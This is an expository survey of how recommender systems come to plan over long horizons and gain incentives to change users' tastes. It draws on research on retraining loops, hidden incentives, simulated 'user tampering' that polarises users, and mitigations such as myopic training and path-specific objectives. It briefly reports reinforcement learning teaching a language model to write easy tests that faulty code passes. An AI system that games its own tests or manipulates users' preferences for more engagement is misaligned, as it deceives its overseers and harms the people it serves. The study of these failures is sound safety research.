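Later outcomes are noisy, and one recommendation has little effect on them. Suppose a better suggestion raises the chance of a click from 5% to 5.5%. By a standard rule of thumb, an experimenter needs about 30,000 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. Suppose the same suggestion also adds one minute to a person's monthly listening, which varies between people with a standard deviation of 600 minutes. To detect that, the experimenter needs nearly six million people in each group and has to wait a month. Kohavi and colleagues also found that running an experiment for longer did not make the estimated effect more precise for several of Bing's key measures.

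It is also hard to decide which recommendation deserves the credit. A listener might discover a podcast through search, ignore it for a week and start listening regularly after seeing it on the home screen. Advertisers often give all the credit for a sale to the last click before it, but *From Clicks to Conversions* (Chagniot, Vasile and Rohde, 2020) points out that the person who clicked may have been going to buy anyway. A company that counts only the immediate response avoids the problem of assigning credit and can use familiar prediction methods.

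Large companies divide work in a way that favours short-term results. At Spotify, separate teams run the home page, search and playlists, and each optimises for immediate results on its own part of the app. If the search team helps someone find a lasting favourite, the benefit may appear in another team's figures.

These systems also take a lot of engineering work. At Kuaishou, the stored histories were so short that only 47% of meetings between a viewer and a video maker could be linked to the previous one, so the team had to build a model to fill in what was missing. At Pinterest, trying out a new label for later actions took about three weeks until engineers rebuilt the system and cut it to two days. Reinforcement learning adds further work, because each part of a site may need its own reward.

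A bad policy can also do more damage than a bad click model, which gets corrected within hours if it overrates a video. If a system wrongly predicts that a dull video will lead to a very good session, it will keep showing that video however few people click on it, and the mistake may take weeks to appear in the long-run figures.

Even when these systems work as intended, the gain may be small, because the item someone most wants now is often also a good long-run choice. In Spotify's banner test, all the methods picked the same podcast for about 37% of users, partly because some countries had only a few shows to choose from.

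## How a one-step system can acquire a longer horizon

Engineers at Facebook, Spotify and Pinterest deliberately gave their systems a longer horizon. A feed can also acquire one without anyone planning it or using reinforcement learning, and its ranking step can stay as simple as a click maximiser's. The longer horizon comes from the label the model learns to predict, or from the process that decides which model stays in use.

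### Retraining on session clicks

Suppose an engineer changes only what a click-based feed logs for each post it shows. The log used to record whether the user clicked that post. Now it records how many posts the user clicked from that one to the end of the session. The engineer trains a model to predict this number and retrains it every week on the latest logs. The feed shows the post with the highest prediction.

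Carroll and colleagues argue that this procedure is equivalent to policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method for finding the policy with the highest long-run reward. They were not aware of any published argument for this, though they found that some people who build recommenders already knew it.

Policy iteration alternates between evaluation and improvement. Evaluation estimates the long-run value Q(s, a) of each item, assuming that the current policy makes all later choices. Improvement changes the policy to pick the item with the highest estimate in every state. In the engineer's feed, retraining on session clicks is the evaluation and greedy ranking is the improvement.

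If the estimates are accurate, a round of this process can't make the policy worse. If changing one choice and then returning to the old policy brings more clicks, making similar improvements at later choices can only add to the gain. The rounds stop when no single change would improve the policy, which in a Markov decision process means it is the best one available.

The earlier example of cats and pandas shows how this works. Users click on cats with probability 0.5 and on pandas with probability 0.4, or 1 if they have clicked on a panda before. A session has five posts but ends early if the user doesn't click. Suppose the feed starts by showing everyone cats, except that one post in 20 is random. The table gives the predicted clicks from each choice to the end of the session, ignoring the small effect of later random posts.

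| Training round | New user, five posts left: cat | New user: panda | Panda fan, four posts left: cat | Panda fan: panda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.97 | 0.775 | 0.94 | 1.875 |
| Second | 0.97 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Third | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

In the first round, a panda looks like a poor choice for a new user. She has a 0.4 chance of clicking it. If she does, the old policy goes back to cats, which bring another 0.94 clicks on average, so the expected total is 0.4 × 1.94, or about 0.775. But a few users have already clicked a panda shown at random, and some of them then saw a second one. The second panda is certain to be clicked and is followed by three cats, for an expected total of 1.875 clicks. The retrained feed therefore keeps showing cats to new users and starts showing pandas to fans.

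That change makes each fan more valuable. In the next logs, a new user who clicks a random panda goes on to click four more, so a panda's score for new users rises to 0.4 × 5 = 2.0, and the feed switches to pandas for them. After the third round, a cat scores 1.3 because a user who clicks it will see pandas next. The panda still scores higher, so the policy stops changing.

New users are now less likely to click on the first post, but they click about twice as often per session because the feed turns them into fans. The model only had to predict a number from the logs to produce this result, without representing a plan to create fans. A model retrained on single clicks would keep showing new users cats, because it would still score a cat at 0.5 and a panda at 0.4 for them.

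Carroll and colleagues conclude that such a system's horizon is best thought of as the longest horizon in the metrics it optimises, which here is the rest of the session. If fans come back the next day and click more pandas, the system still gives those clicks no weight.

The argument assumes that the estimates are accurate, even for items the policy rarely shows, and that users respond the same way from one round to the next. Carroll and colleagues warn that good estimates are hard to get and that real users and content keep changing. Real systems also filter and reorder posts after scoring them, often to add variety. According to the paper, no one has yet studied how much all this weakens the effect in practice.

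Old logs can also delay the switch. In the procedure that Carroll and colleagues describe, each round trains on data from the latest policy. If the engineer instead trained on a full year of logs, the estimate for pandas would mix the old value of 0.775 with the new value of 2.0. It would exceed the cats' 0.97 only after about eight weeks, when about 16% of the logs came from after the first change.

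The guarantee also requires a metric that adds up over successive choices, as the clicks left in a session do. A count of clicks over the next 30 days that restarts at every post doesn't meet this requirement. It would score a choice on day 20 by clicks up to day 50, including many that it left out when scoring the choice on day 1. Retraining on such a metric still lengthens the horizon, but it may not converge on the best policy.

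### What YouTube's ranking model predicted

Carroll and colleagues give YouTube in 2016 as their example of a system that greedily optimised a long-term metric, which they say was the watch time of a whole session. They cite *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016), but that paper describes a shorter-term metric. In a passage that appears in Tubefilter's *Reverse Engineering The YouTube Algorithm* (2017), the ranking objective is "generally a simple function of expected watch time per impression".

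*Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022) gives the formula. The model is a logistic regression in which each clicked impression counts in proportion to how long the user watched that video. For N impressions and k clicks, with Tᵢ the time spent on clicked video i and p the click-through rate, the odds that the model learns are:

odds = ΣTᵢ / (N − k) = (average watch time per impression) / (1 − p)

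Suppose 1,000 impressions bring ten clicks and 50 minutes of viewing. The odds are 50/990, or 0.0505, and the average watch time per impression is 0.05 minutes. The two are nearly equal because few impressions end in a click. The formula includes only time spent on the video shown, not on whatever the user watched next, so retraining on this label would not give the model a session-long horizon.

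The mistake is in the example and doesn't affect the argument. Pinterest is a better example because its labels cover whole sessions. But its live tests only compared feeds with and without those labels, so they can't show whether repeated retraining added to the gains.

### Settling down without looking ahead

A model that predicts only the next response can also change in stages until it settles, which may look like planning from outside. Researchers use the term performative prediction for cases where a model's predictions change the data it will later have to predict. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo and colleagues, studies the effects of repeatedly retraining such a model on the data it has just produced.

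Let θ stand for the model's settings, and D(θ) for the data that people produce when a site uses those settings. Risk(θ, D) is the average loss of model θ on data D. A model can then be good in two ways:

performatively stable: θₛ minimises Risk(θ, D(θₛ)) over all θ

performatively optimal: θₒ minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)) over all θ

A model θₛ is stable if no other model would do better on the data that θₛ produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. An optimal model does at least as well as any other when each is evaluated on the data it would itself produce.

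Suppose, for example, that a site displays a cookery video more prominently the more clicks it predicts, so that when it predicts a click rate of θ, the actual rate is 0.2 + 0.5θ. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 for a click and 0 for no click. If the site first predicts 0.2, 30% of users click. Retraining raises the prediction to 0.3, and then 35% click. With further retraining, the prediction rises to 0.35, then 0.375, and approaches 0.4. At a prediction of 0.4, 40% of users click, so the model is stable, and its average loss is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

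In this example, the average loss of a prediction θ, including its effect on users, is 0.2 + 0.1θ, which is lowest, at 0.20, when the prediction is zero. A model that predicts no clicks is wrong, since a fifth of users click anyway, but it makes the video so inconspicuous that users become easier to predict. Retraining doesn't find this solution because each round treats the latest users' behaviour as fixed and fits it as well as it can.

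In the example, each retraining halves the distance to the stable point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in a similar way when the loss is smooth and sufficiently curved and the data don't change too much in response to the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. They also note that a stable model doesn't necessarily have the lowest possible risk, nor is the model with the lowest risk necessarily stable. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, add that stable models can be far from optimal, and they develop methods that minimise performative risk directly.

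Unlike ordinary retraining, those methods account in advance for how people will respond to the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) relates the problem to a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and chooses with the follower's response in mind. A site that applied such a method to the cookery video would have a reason to make users more predictable.

Retraining on single clicks can also lead to the panda policy, even though the objective ignores later clicks. Suppose fondness for pandas lasts from one visit to the next, and the click model doesn't distinguish fans from other users. If a share f of users are fans, the average chance of a click on a panda is 0.4 + 0.6f, which exceeds 0.5 once more than a sixth of users are fans. If one post in 20 is chosen at random, and half of those are pandas, reaching that share takes about 20 posts per user. The feed then switches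 to pandas for everyone, which makes many more users fans. It switches only after enough users have changed for pandas to bring more immediate clicks, whereas the feed trained on session clicks switched while pandas still brought fewer.

### Selecting among learners

Even when each model is trained only on the next response, an outer loop can select models by their performance over time. Krueger and colleagues studied whether this selection can make supposedly short-sighted learners act for later benefit.

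"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" calls an incentive absent if the behaviour wouldn't improve performance. An incentive can also be present but hidden, like the incentive to create panda fans in a one-step feed. It becomes revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than by chance. A learner may still fail to pursue a revealed incentive, because it has too little data or because another strategy performs better.

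A news site might score its recommender on how accurately it predicts clicks. If some users are harder to predict than others, the recommender has an incentive to drive them away, because its score would rise. A learner that gets no feedback on how its choices affect who comes back won't learn to act on that incentive. But an outer loop that compares recommenders after some of their users have left may favour the ones that drove away the users who were hard to predict.

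For their outer loop, Krueger and colleagues mainly used population-based training, a method for tuning machine learning systems. Many learners train side by side. Every T steps, the method ranks them, replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. It copies everything a learner has learned as well as its settings, which gives it more control than most tuning methods.

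### Two tests of short-sightedness

Krueger and colleagues built two small tests, each giving a learner a simple way to gain later by losing a little now. The learner passes if it ignores the opportunity.

In one test, the learner has to forecast two random numbers at every step. Both have an average of zero, so forecasting zero for each minimises the expected squared error at the current step. But if the learner's forecast for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, a learner that always forecasts just above 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to its expected error on that number but can eliminate its error on the first, which cuts its total error per step from 2 to about 1.25.

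The other test is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per step, compared with −0.5 for one that always defects. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the learner should consider only the current reward and defect.

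Without an outer loop, the standard learners passed both tests almost every time. With population-based training, they often failed, especially in large populations and with frequent selection. The individual learners still trained on the immediate loss or reward, so the change in behaviour came from selection.

One explanation is that an outer loop can optimise reward over more steps than the learners inside it do. To test this, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised the total reward over the last T steps. The learners cooperated when T was greater than 1, but not when it was 1.

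Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even when it ranked learners after every step by that step's reward alone. This is likely because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, and it receives the benefit of that earlier move now. Suppose five learners all cooperate and earn 0. If one switches to defecting, it earns 0.5 and ranks first, so the method copies it. On the next step, the defector earns −0.5 because its previous move was a defection, and it falls below the cooperators. This makes it hard for defection to take over.

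The same correlation misled one ordinary learner with no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, with a discount factor of zero and 10% random moves. In 10 of 30 runs, it learned to cooperate most of the time. They had to choose the starting conditions to get this result; otherwise, the learner always defected. But in the runs where it learned to cooperate, the cooperation persisted, even in tests of 50,000 steps.

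A click model could make a similar mistake if its inputs omit the relevant part of a user's state. In the earlier clickbait example, trusting users click news with probability 0.09, and disillusioned users click clickbait with probability 0.02. Suppose a site has shown one group mainly clickbait and another mainly news, and the model has no data on which users still trust the site. In the logs, the click rate is close to 0.02 for clickbait and close to 0.09 for news, so the model ranks news first. News is the better long-run choice, but the model ranks it first only because its estimates mix the effect of today's item with the effect of what the user saw before.

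### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step one user arrives, the recommender chooses the top article, and the user clicks an article according to her interests. Her type's interest in the top article's subject then grows a little, and users of her type become more or less likely to use the site, depending on how much the article appealed to them. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict which article the user will click.

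Each trial ran 20 recommenders at once, each with its own copy of the site. In 20 of the 40 trials, an outer loop compared the recommenders' accuracy every ten steps and copied the best over the worst. Each of these trials had a matching trial that started from the same random numbers but did not use this selection.

Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, a site typically had only one type of user left. Users would have changed even without selection, because the simulation makes interest grow in whatever is at the top, so the experiment tests whether selection adds to that change.

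Recommenders might change users more just because they are more accurate. To check this, Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, the ones that had gone through selection had changed their users more. At low accuracy, they had changed their users less, which suggests that only fairly strong recommenders could exploit the opportunity to change users.

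The results held for a range of settings, provided that the user types started out about equally common and the mix of users changed faster than their interests did. The experiment is still a toy demonstration that selection can reveal a hidden incentive, and it gives little indication of how large the effect would be on a real site. Public code replicates parts of the prisoner's dilemma test, but there doesn't seem to be a published replication of the news experiment with real users.

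### Moving learners between groups of users

Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentives again with a method they call context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. For example, learner 1 acts in copy 2, then in copy 3, and so on. If it sacrifices reward to cooperate in copy 2, the benefit goes to the next learner to arrive there, which is a competitor, so selection no longer favours the sacrifice. The method works fully only if there are more learners than steps between rounds of selection, so that no learner returns to a copy before the next round.

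In the two small tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to its level without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection at every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping also stopped Q-learning from settling into cooperation.

Context swapping failed on the simulated news site, where users changed about as fast and as far as before. Without the outer loop, it mainly made learning harder. In the small tests, the same action is best in every copy, so a learner can move between copies without relearning anything. On the news site, the users in each copy change differently, so predictions that suit one copy's users may be wrong for the next. Krueger and colleagues concluded that the method was unsuitable for that environment.

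A company could do something similar by moving users between versions of a feed every day, as Google's advertising researchers did when they chose a new set of users for one of their comparison groups each day. But if the feed builds a detailed history of each person, the effects of one version would still carry over to the next.

### When staff select the winner

People can also act as the outer loop. Suppose a team at the panda site tests a rule that opens every session with a panda post, for variety. The click model still predicts one click at a time, and it already shows pandas to fans. The rule lowers the click rate on the first post from 0.5 to 0.4, but raises the average number of clicks per session from 0.97 to 2.0. The team will drop the rule if it judges changes by clicks on the first post, but will keep it if it judges them by clicks per session, even if nobody on the team knows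 that the rule works by creating fans.

Krueger and colleagues tested only automatic selection, so applying their argument to selection by staff extends it. Companies have documented several parts of this process. Covington and colleagues wrote that YouTube's ranking objective was "constantly being tuned based on live A/B testing results", so staff were already selecting among versions of a model that looked one video ahead. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube had two new internal metrics, total time on the site and "quality watch time", and that they influenced much more than recommendations. According to the trade site PPC Land, a YouTube director, Beaupré, described the goal as long-term value to users, which the company measures by whether people return to the site and feel they got value from it. He added that no single metric is a good guide to value.

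Staff can also override a short-term measure. When YouTube first used watch time in its recommendations, views immediately fell by 20%, according to the company, which kept the change because it thought viewers would get more value. YouTube doesn't describe a long experiment that showed more viewers coming back, so this isn't an example of selection by retention.

The best-documented case is Google's search ads, where studies of ad blindness led the company to change its ad ranking formula. The click predictions in the formula still covered only one impression, but a change in users influenced which formula the company kept, and here the longer horizon favoured better ads.

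None of these accounts shows that staff kept a version of a feed because it had changed users' tastes. Selection by staff is also slower than selection in the simulations. Someone who waits three months for each result can make only four successive choices a year, whereas the simulated news site went through a round of selection every ten steps. Companies partly compensate by running many tests at once. But a typical test compares a few settings, such as the weight on replies, and a weight can't encode a detailed strategy for changing each user. When staff test a whole new model, selection can act on more than a few settings, because they adopt everything the winning model has learned.

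### Four conditions that must hold together

Later outcomes must affect which item, model or setting wins, so it isn't enough for a site to record or forecast return visits.

The process must also distinguish changed users from unchanged ones. Suppose the model that predicts session clicks is given the number of posts left but not whether the user has clicked a panda. If one post in 20 is chosen at random, only about 2% of the users who reach the second post are fans. Averaged over everyone at that point, a panda scores about 0.77 and a cat 0.94, so the feed never learns to create fans or to show them pandas. In an A/B test, the model doesn't need to identify fans, because each version keeps its own users and the company can compare the groups.

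To acquire a longer horizon, the system must have tried the relevant actions. The panda feed can switch only if some users click one random panda and then see another. If one post in 20 is random and half of those are pandas, this happens at the start of about one session in 4,000, which is enough for a large site. A strategy that needs five particular posts in a row would come up by chance in about one session in 100 million, even with only two kinds of post. Retraining can still build a long strategy backwards from its last step, as happened when the system learned what to show fans before it learned to create them, but each step has to raise the metric under the policy in use at the time.

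Finally, the signal must be large enough to distinguish from noise. Suppose a company's changes typically move the monthly return rate by 0.02 percentage points in either direction, and its tests measure that rate with a standard error of 0.1 points. If the true effects and the measurement errors are both normally distributed, the best estimate of a change's true effect is about 4% of the measured effect. A version that seems to raise the return rate by 0.2 points has probably raised it by less than 0.01, and most winning versions win by chance. With 100 times as many users in each test, the standard error would fall to 0.01 points and the best estimate would be 80% of the measured effect. Only the largest platforms can run tests of that size, so they are the most likely to select for small, slow changes in their users.

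## When changing the user pays, and designs meant to prevent it

A system with a longer horizon counts clicks that arrive after a user has changed, so changing her may increase its total clicks. Whether it does depends on how much more she clicks afterwards and how many clicks are lost while she is changing. Carroll and colleagues analyse this trade-off in their 2024 paper, starting from a formal version of the definition of influence given earlier.

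### Influence compared with what?

The model gives each user a cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how she responds to an item, such as her tastes, beliefs or mood. The state can change at every step, so a series of interactions produces a path (θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, …). Since chance plays a part, the definition compares the probabilities of paths. A policy π influences the user if:

P(path | π) ≠ P(path | π₀)

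Here π₀ is the policy of doing nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if the inequality holds for every policy that is optimal under that objective. If one optimal policy leaves the probabilities as they were, the designer can choose it without doing worse on the objective.

The test gives only a yes or no answer, so it doesn't measure how much a user changed or whether the change was good for her. It also doesn't specify what counts as part of her state. A reader who has just finished three football reports may not want a fourth, for example, and designers could reasonably disagree about whether her preferences have changed.

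Comparing the user with her earlier self would be easier, because it needs no imagined alternative, but it would wrongly attribute to the feed the changes in taste that happen on their own. It would also miss the effect of a feed that keeps a 14-year-old's taste in music fixed for ten years. Carroll and colleagues call this effect lock-in, and the do-nothing comparison detects it.

The main objection is that every feed has to show something, so none can serve as a baseline with no influence. Researchers have used posts in date order, random posts, another recommender and no platform at all as baselines, and the choice can determine how much influence a recommender appears to have. In the earlier model of a viewer who likes both football and cookery, a feed that picks a fifth of its posts at random ends up showing a football fan 90% football, and her interest in football settles at 0.90. If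 90% of all new posts are about football, a feed in date order would also take her to 0.90, so by that baseline the recommender hardly influences her. It influences her a great deal when compared with random picks split evenly between the two topics, which would leave her at 0.50.

Carroll and colleagues accept that the baseline is hard to define in practice, but still find it useful for theory. They argue that designers should be more cautious where it is unclear what doing nothing would mean. Their position seems right for their theorem, which needs only some fixed baseline, but it doesn't help a company that has to report how much its feed influences people.

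### A theorem about long horizons

The theorem covers a simple case in which the user has two possible states, original and changed. The system can change her by taking a particular action at the right moment. Chance plays no part, and the change is permanent. The system adds up her responses in whatever state she is in when she gives them, which is how a recommender normally counts clicks.

Let r₀ be the highest average reward per step that any policy can earn while leaving her unchanged. Let r₁ be the average that some policy can earn once she has changed. Theorem 1 says:

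if r₁ − r₀ > ε for some ε > 0, then for a long enough horizon every optimal policy changes the user

To change the user, the system gives up a fixed amount of reward, C, and afterwards it receives about r₁ − r₀ more at every step. The total gain has no upper limit as the horizon grows, and it exceeds C once the number of steps after the change passes roughly C/(r₁ − r₀).

Suppose a viewer clicks 8% of the posts in her feed. If the feed shows her 20 posts of an unfamiliar kind, she clicks only 5% of them, but she acquires a taste for them and clicks 9% of posts from then on. The feed loses 0.6 clicks over the first 20 posts and gains 0.01 clicks per post afterwards, so it takes another 60 posts to break even. Changing her taste therefore increases total clicks over any horizon longer than 80 posts.

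With discounting, the change increases the total discounted reward only if γ is above about 0.986. It would not do so at the values of 0.75 and 0.9 used in the recent Pinterest and music systems. A faster change still could, as in the panda feed, where a change over two posts increased the total once γ passed 0.67.

The theorem doesn't show that r₁ is larger than r₀ for real users, though there are reasons to expect it in some cases. Carroll and colleagues (2022) point out that a site may have more content for some tastes than for others, and that people with strong preferences may engage more than people with mild ones. If users drift back to their old tastes, the system has to keep giving up reward to maintain the change, and the theorem no longer applies directly. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a learning system would find the policy with the higher long-run reward.

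A higher reward after the change also doesn't mean the user wanted it. In an example from Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper, the original user scores doing nothing at 5 and the influencing action at 0. Once changed, she scores doing nothing at 25 and the influencing action at 20. She prefers doing nothing in both states, by the same margin. But a system that keeps influencing her gets 20 per step after the first, compared with 5 for leaving her alone, so a system that maximises total reward over a long horizon acts against the wishes of both versions of her. Adding up clicks has the same flaw if a change makes someone click more on everything.

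### No horizon removes every incentive

The clickbait model showed that even the shortest horizon can be harmful, although Theorem 1 seems to favour short horizons. Carroll and colleagues separate three effects of a longer horizon. It gives the system time for influence that takes many steps, it leaves more time to benefit from that influence, and it makes the system account for later downsides. The first two effects add incentives for influence, while the third can remove them.

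They use clickbait and addiction as examples of the conflict. An invented example shows how it could arise. It reuses the clickbait model, in which a user clicks on clickbait with probability 0.12, on news with probability 0.09, and on news after clickbait with probability 0.04, and adds a series of habit-forming short clips. The user clicks on 6% of the first five clips and 15% of all later ones, although she would rather not have the habit.

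| Steps counted | Clickbait once, then news | News only | Habit-forming clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.12** | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.28 | **0.45** | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 1.80 | **2.55** |

Of these three plans, clickbait is best with a horizon of one step, news with a horizon of two to seven, and the habit-forming clips with a horizon of eight or more. Lengthening the horizon from one step to 20 would therefore get rid of clickbait, but it would also create an incentive for the system to form the habit.

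This example has a safe range in the middle, but another might not. If users lost trust only after ten clickbait items, a horizon short enough to rule out the habit could be too short to include the damage from clickbait. Influence can also be the better plan only at intermediate horizons. In one of the paper's constructed cases, doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step, while influence gives −10 at each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influence is the better plan for horizons of 6 to 15 steps and the worse one for all others.

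According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored optimising over longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Their graph showing addiction replacing clickbait is hypothetical, and they consider it an open question whether deployed reinforcement learning recommenders learn harmful long-term strategies.

### A simulated feed that polarises its users

Two simulations show a learning system finding such a strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a recommender to show a user 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each click earned a reward of 1, and the discount factor was 0.999, so the last post counted almost as much as the first. The system knew only how many posts from each source it had shown and how many of those the user had clicked, and had no direct information about anyone's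 politics.

There were five kinds of user. A strongly left-wing user, for example, started with a 0.4 chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 0.1 chance of clicking a post of either other kind. Whenever a partisan user saw a post from the opposing side, her chance of clicking posts from her own side was multiplied by a random factor that averaged more than one. The main text caps this chance at 0.75, though an appendix gives the cap as 1.

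The recommender was an ordinary Q-learner. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the session showing left-wing and centrist posts to identify their leaning. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked. In the second half it showed mainly left-wing posts, which they clicked more often than before. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With centrists, whose preferences no post could change, it kept to the content they already liked. It behaved similarly with four kinds of user that were not included in its training.

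Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering when it makes a choice that the same training wouldn't have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. This is narrower than Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence. A one-step click maximiser that shows a trusting user clickbait influences her, but it isn't tampering, because it would have learned to show clickbait even if her trust never changed.

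The direction of the result comes entirely from the assumption about users, because the simulation allows no way to make anyone click more except showing partisans the other side. Whether tampering increases total clicks depends on the size of the random factor, and the paper says only that its average is above one. Suppose each opposing post multiplies a strong left-winger's chance of clicking left-wing posts by 1.1. Seven right-wing posts would raise that chance from 0.4 to the cap of 0.75, and if left-wing posts followed, the whole session would average about 18 clicks, compared with 12 for left-wing posts throughout. If the factor were 1.01, the same plan would average about 10.6 clicks, and no number of opposing posts would raise the total above 12.

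The assumption has some basis, since Kasirzadeh and Evans took it from research by Bail and colleagues in which exposure to opposing views made some people more polarised. But that research measured political attitudes, and the simulation rests on the further assumption that the effect carries over to clicks.

The simulation does show that a standard method can discover a three-stage plan that gives up some reward along the way, without any model of politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans used a small-scale version of Q-learning that is guaranteed to approach the best policy, so they leave open whether the neural networks on real platforms would find such a plan. They also tested a crude policy that picked sources at random for the first ten posts and then stayed with the one the user had clicked most. This less manipulative policy got a similar reward, yet the learner kept settling on tampering,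 which they see as a reason for more concern. However, the random stage would show a partisan about three opposing posts, so the crude policy probably gained from some polarisation too.

### Preferences pulled to one spot

In their 2022 simulation, Carroll and colleagues instead used a model of preference change from economics, in which people partly choose their preferences according to what they expect will serve them best. Someone who expects to see mostly football therefore has a reason to come to like it.

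In a simulation, a recommender trained by reinforcement learning drove users' preferences towards a single spot. A one-step recommender, tested on the same users, pulled their preferences towards the same spot, but less strongly. When users saw random items instead, their preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction.

Carroll and colleagues also trained a recommender with a penalty for changing its users' preferences. They compared it with the one-step and reinforcement learning recommenders, scoring each on how well it did without moving preferences away from where random items would have taken them. By this measure, the reinforcement learning recommender scored 35% worse than the one-step recommender, which scored 40% worse than the one with the penalty.

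Here too, much of the result comes from the model of users. In that model preferences follow the feed, so any recommender that concentrates on one kind of item will tend to concentrate users' tastes. The penalised recommender's lead is also partly built in, because it was trained to avoid the kind of change that the measure penalises. The comparison between the other two recommenders is more informative, since neither was trained on the measure. It fits the view that a longer horizon adds to the influence a one-step system already has.

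### Keeping the horizon at one step

The simplest proposal is to keep recommenders short-sighted. A one-step system would never show a left-winger ten right-wing posts to get more clicks later. Krueger and colleagues favoured this approach, with context swapping to stop an outer loop from undoing the short-sightedness.

A short-sighted objective removes the incentive for planned influence on users, but its main weakness is that unplanned influence remains, as in the clickbait model. A company that uses one also loses the benefits of optimising for the long run, such as Spotify's gains in lasting podcast listening. The company may not know whether its system is short-sighted, since retraining on session clicks can lengthen the system's planning horizon without anyone noticing.

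*MONA* (2025) tested a way to keep some foresight in a one-step system, though on AI agents instead of feeds. Farquhar and other researchers at Google DeepMind rewarded each action for its immediate result and for whether an overseer judged it a sensible step towards the goal, and they prevented later rewards from reinforcing earlier actions. In one task, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write easy tests that a faulty program could pass, and the one-step method largely avoided this.

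A feed could use the same idea by having editors rate whether an item is likely to serve a viewer well over the coming months. The system would then rely on the editors' foresight and have no reason to try things out on viewers for later gain. But the experiment involved no users whose tastes could change, so it can't show whether editors would notice a slow shift in tastes that isn't visible in any single item.

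### Estimating and penalising the change

To use the penalty from the 2022 simulation, a company must predict how a new feed would change people before launching it. Carroll and colleagues propose learning to make this prediction from old logs. They train a neural network on what users saw and chose, and the network infers each user's preferences at the next step. To predict a new feed's effect, they let the feed pick some items, use the network to predict which one the user would choose, add that choice to the user's history and repeat. They then compare the predicted preferences with those that would result from changes they consider safe, such as the changes random items would cause.

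The comparison uses the items that the user would choose under the new feed:

distance = Σ (value of the item given her new preferences − value given her safe preferences)

A football fan might have interests of 0.9 in football and 0.1 in cookery, when random posts would have left them at 0.5 each. A football post adds 0.4 to the distance and a cookery post subtracts 0.4. If nine in ten of the posts she chooses are about football, the distance grows by 0.32 per post on average. The recommender's reward falls in proportion, so extra clicks increase it overall only if they outweigh the penalty for changing her interests.

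The method needs an accurate rule for how preferences lead to choices, and it has to predict behaviour under untried feeds. Carroll and colleagues hope that logs from many different feeds would make such predictions reliable. In their simulation, the learned model predicted changes almost as well as one given the true rules.

A more basic problem is that the penalty applies to every departure from the safe set, good or bad. It penalises a feed as much for helping someone discover a lasting love of cookery as for making someone obsessed with football. Carroll and colleagues admit that the list of safe changes will never be complete and that the method will penalise some harmless policies. Random posts aren't neutral either, as they also moved the simulated users in a particular direction.

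The formula also increases the distance when users come to value what they see more than they otherwise would have, and reduces it when they come to value it less, so a feed that puts people off its own content can have a negative distance. For example, a disillusioned user who values a headline at 0.02 instead of 0.12 lowers the total by 0.10. Carroll and colleagues note that other measures could replace theirs, and one that added changes in both directions to the total would avoid this problem.

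### Scoring as if the user had not changed

Another approach changes what the system gets credit for. A recommendation can lead to later clicks by altering the situation, for instance by leaving a film half-watched, or by altering the user. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's causal diagrams, the route through the user runs from the recommendation to the user's hidden preferences to later rewards. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, train a system on the effects that don't pass through a sensitive part of the world, such as those preferences.

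The system therefore needs an assumption about what the user's preferences would otherwise have been. One option is to freeze them at the start, but Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of a user who becomes interested in politics for her own reasons. A system that relied on her old preferences would go on hiding political articles from her. The alternative is to let preferences develop as they would have done without the system. Carroll and colleagues write this objective as:

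score = Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π₀) × R_θ(sₜ, aₜ)

At each step t, the score averages the rewards R_θ that the user would give in each possible state θ, weighted by the probability that she would be in that state if the system had done nothing.

On the panda site, this removes the system's incentive to turn users into panda fans. Users who have never clicked a panda post click one with probability 0.4, and the objective holds that probability fixed for the whole session. Five panda posts then score about 0.66 clicks and five cat posts score 0.97, so the system shows cats.

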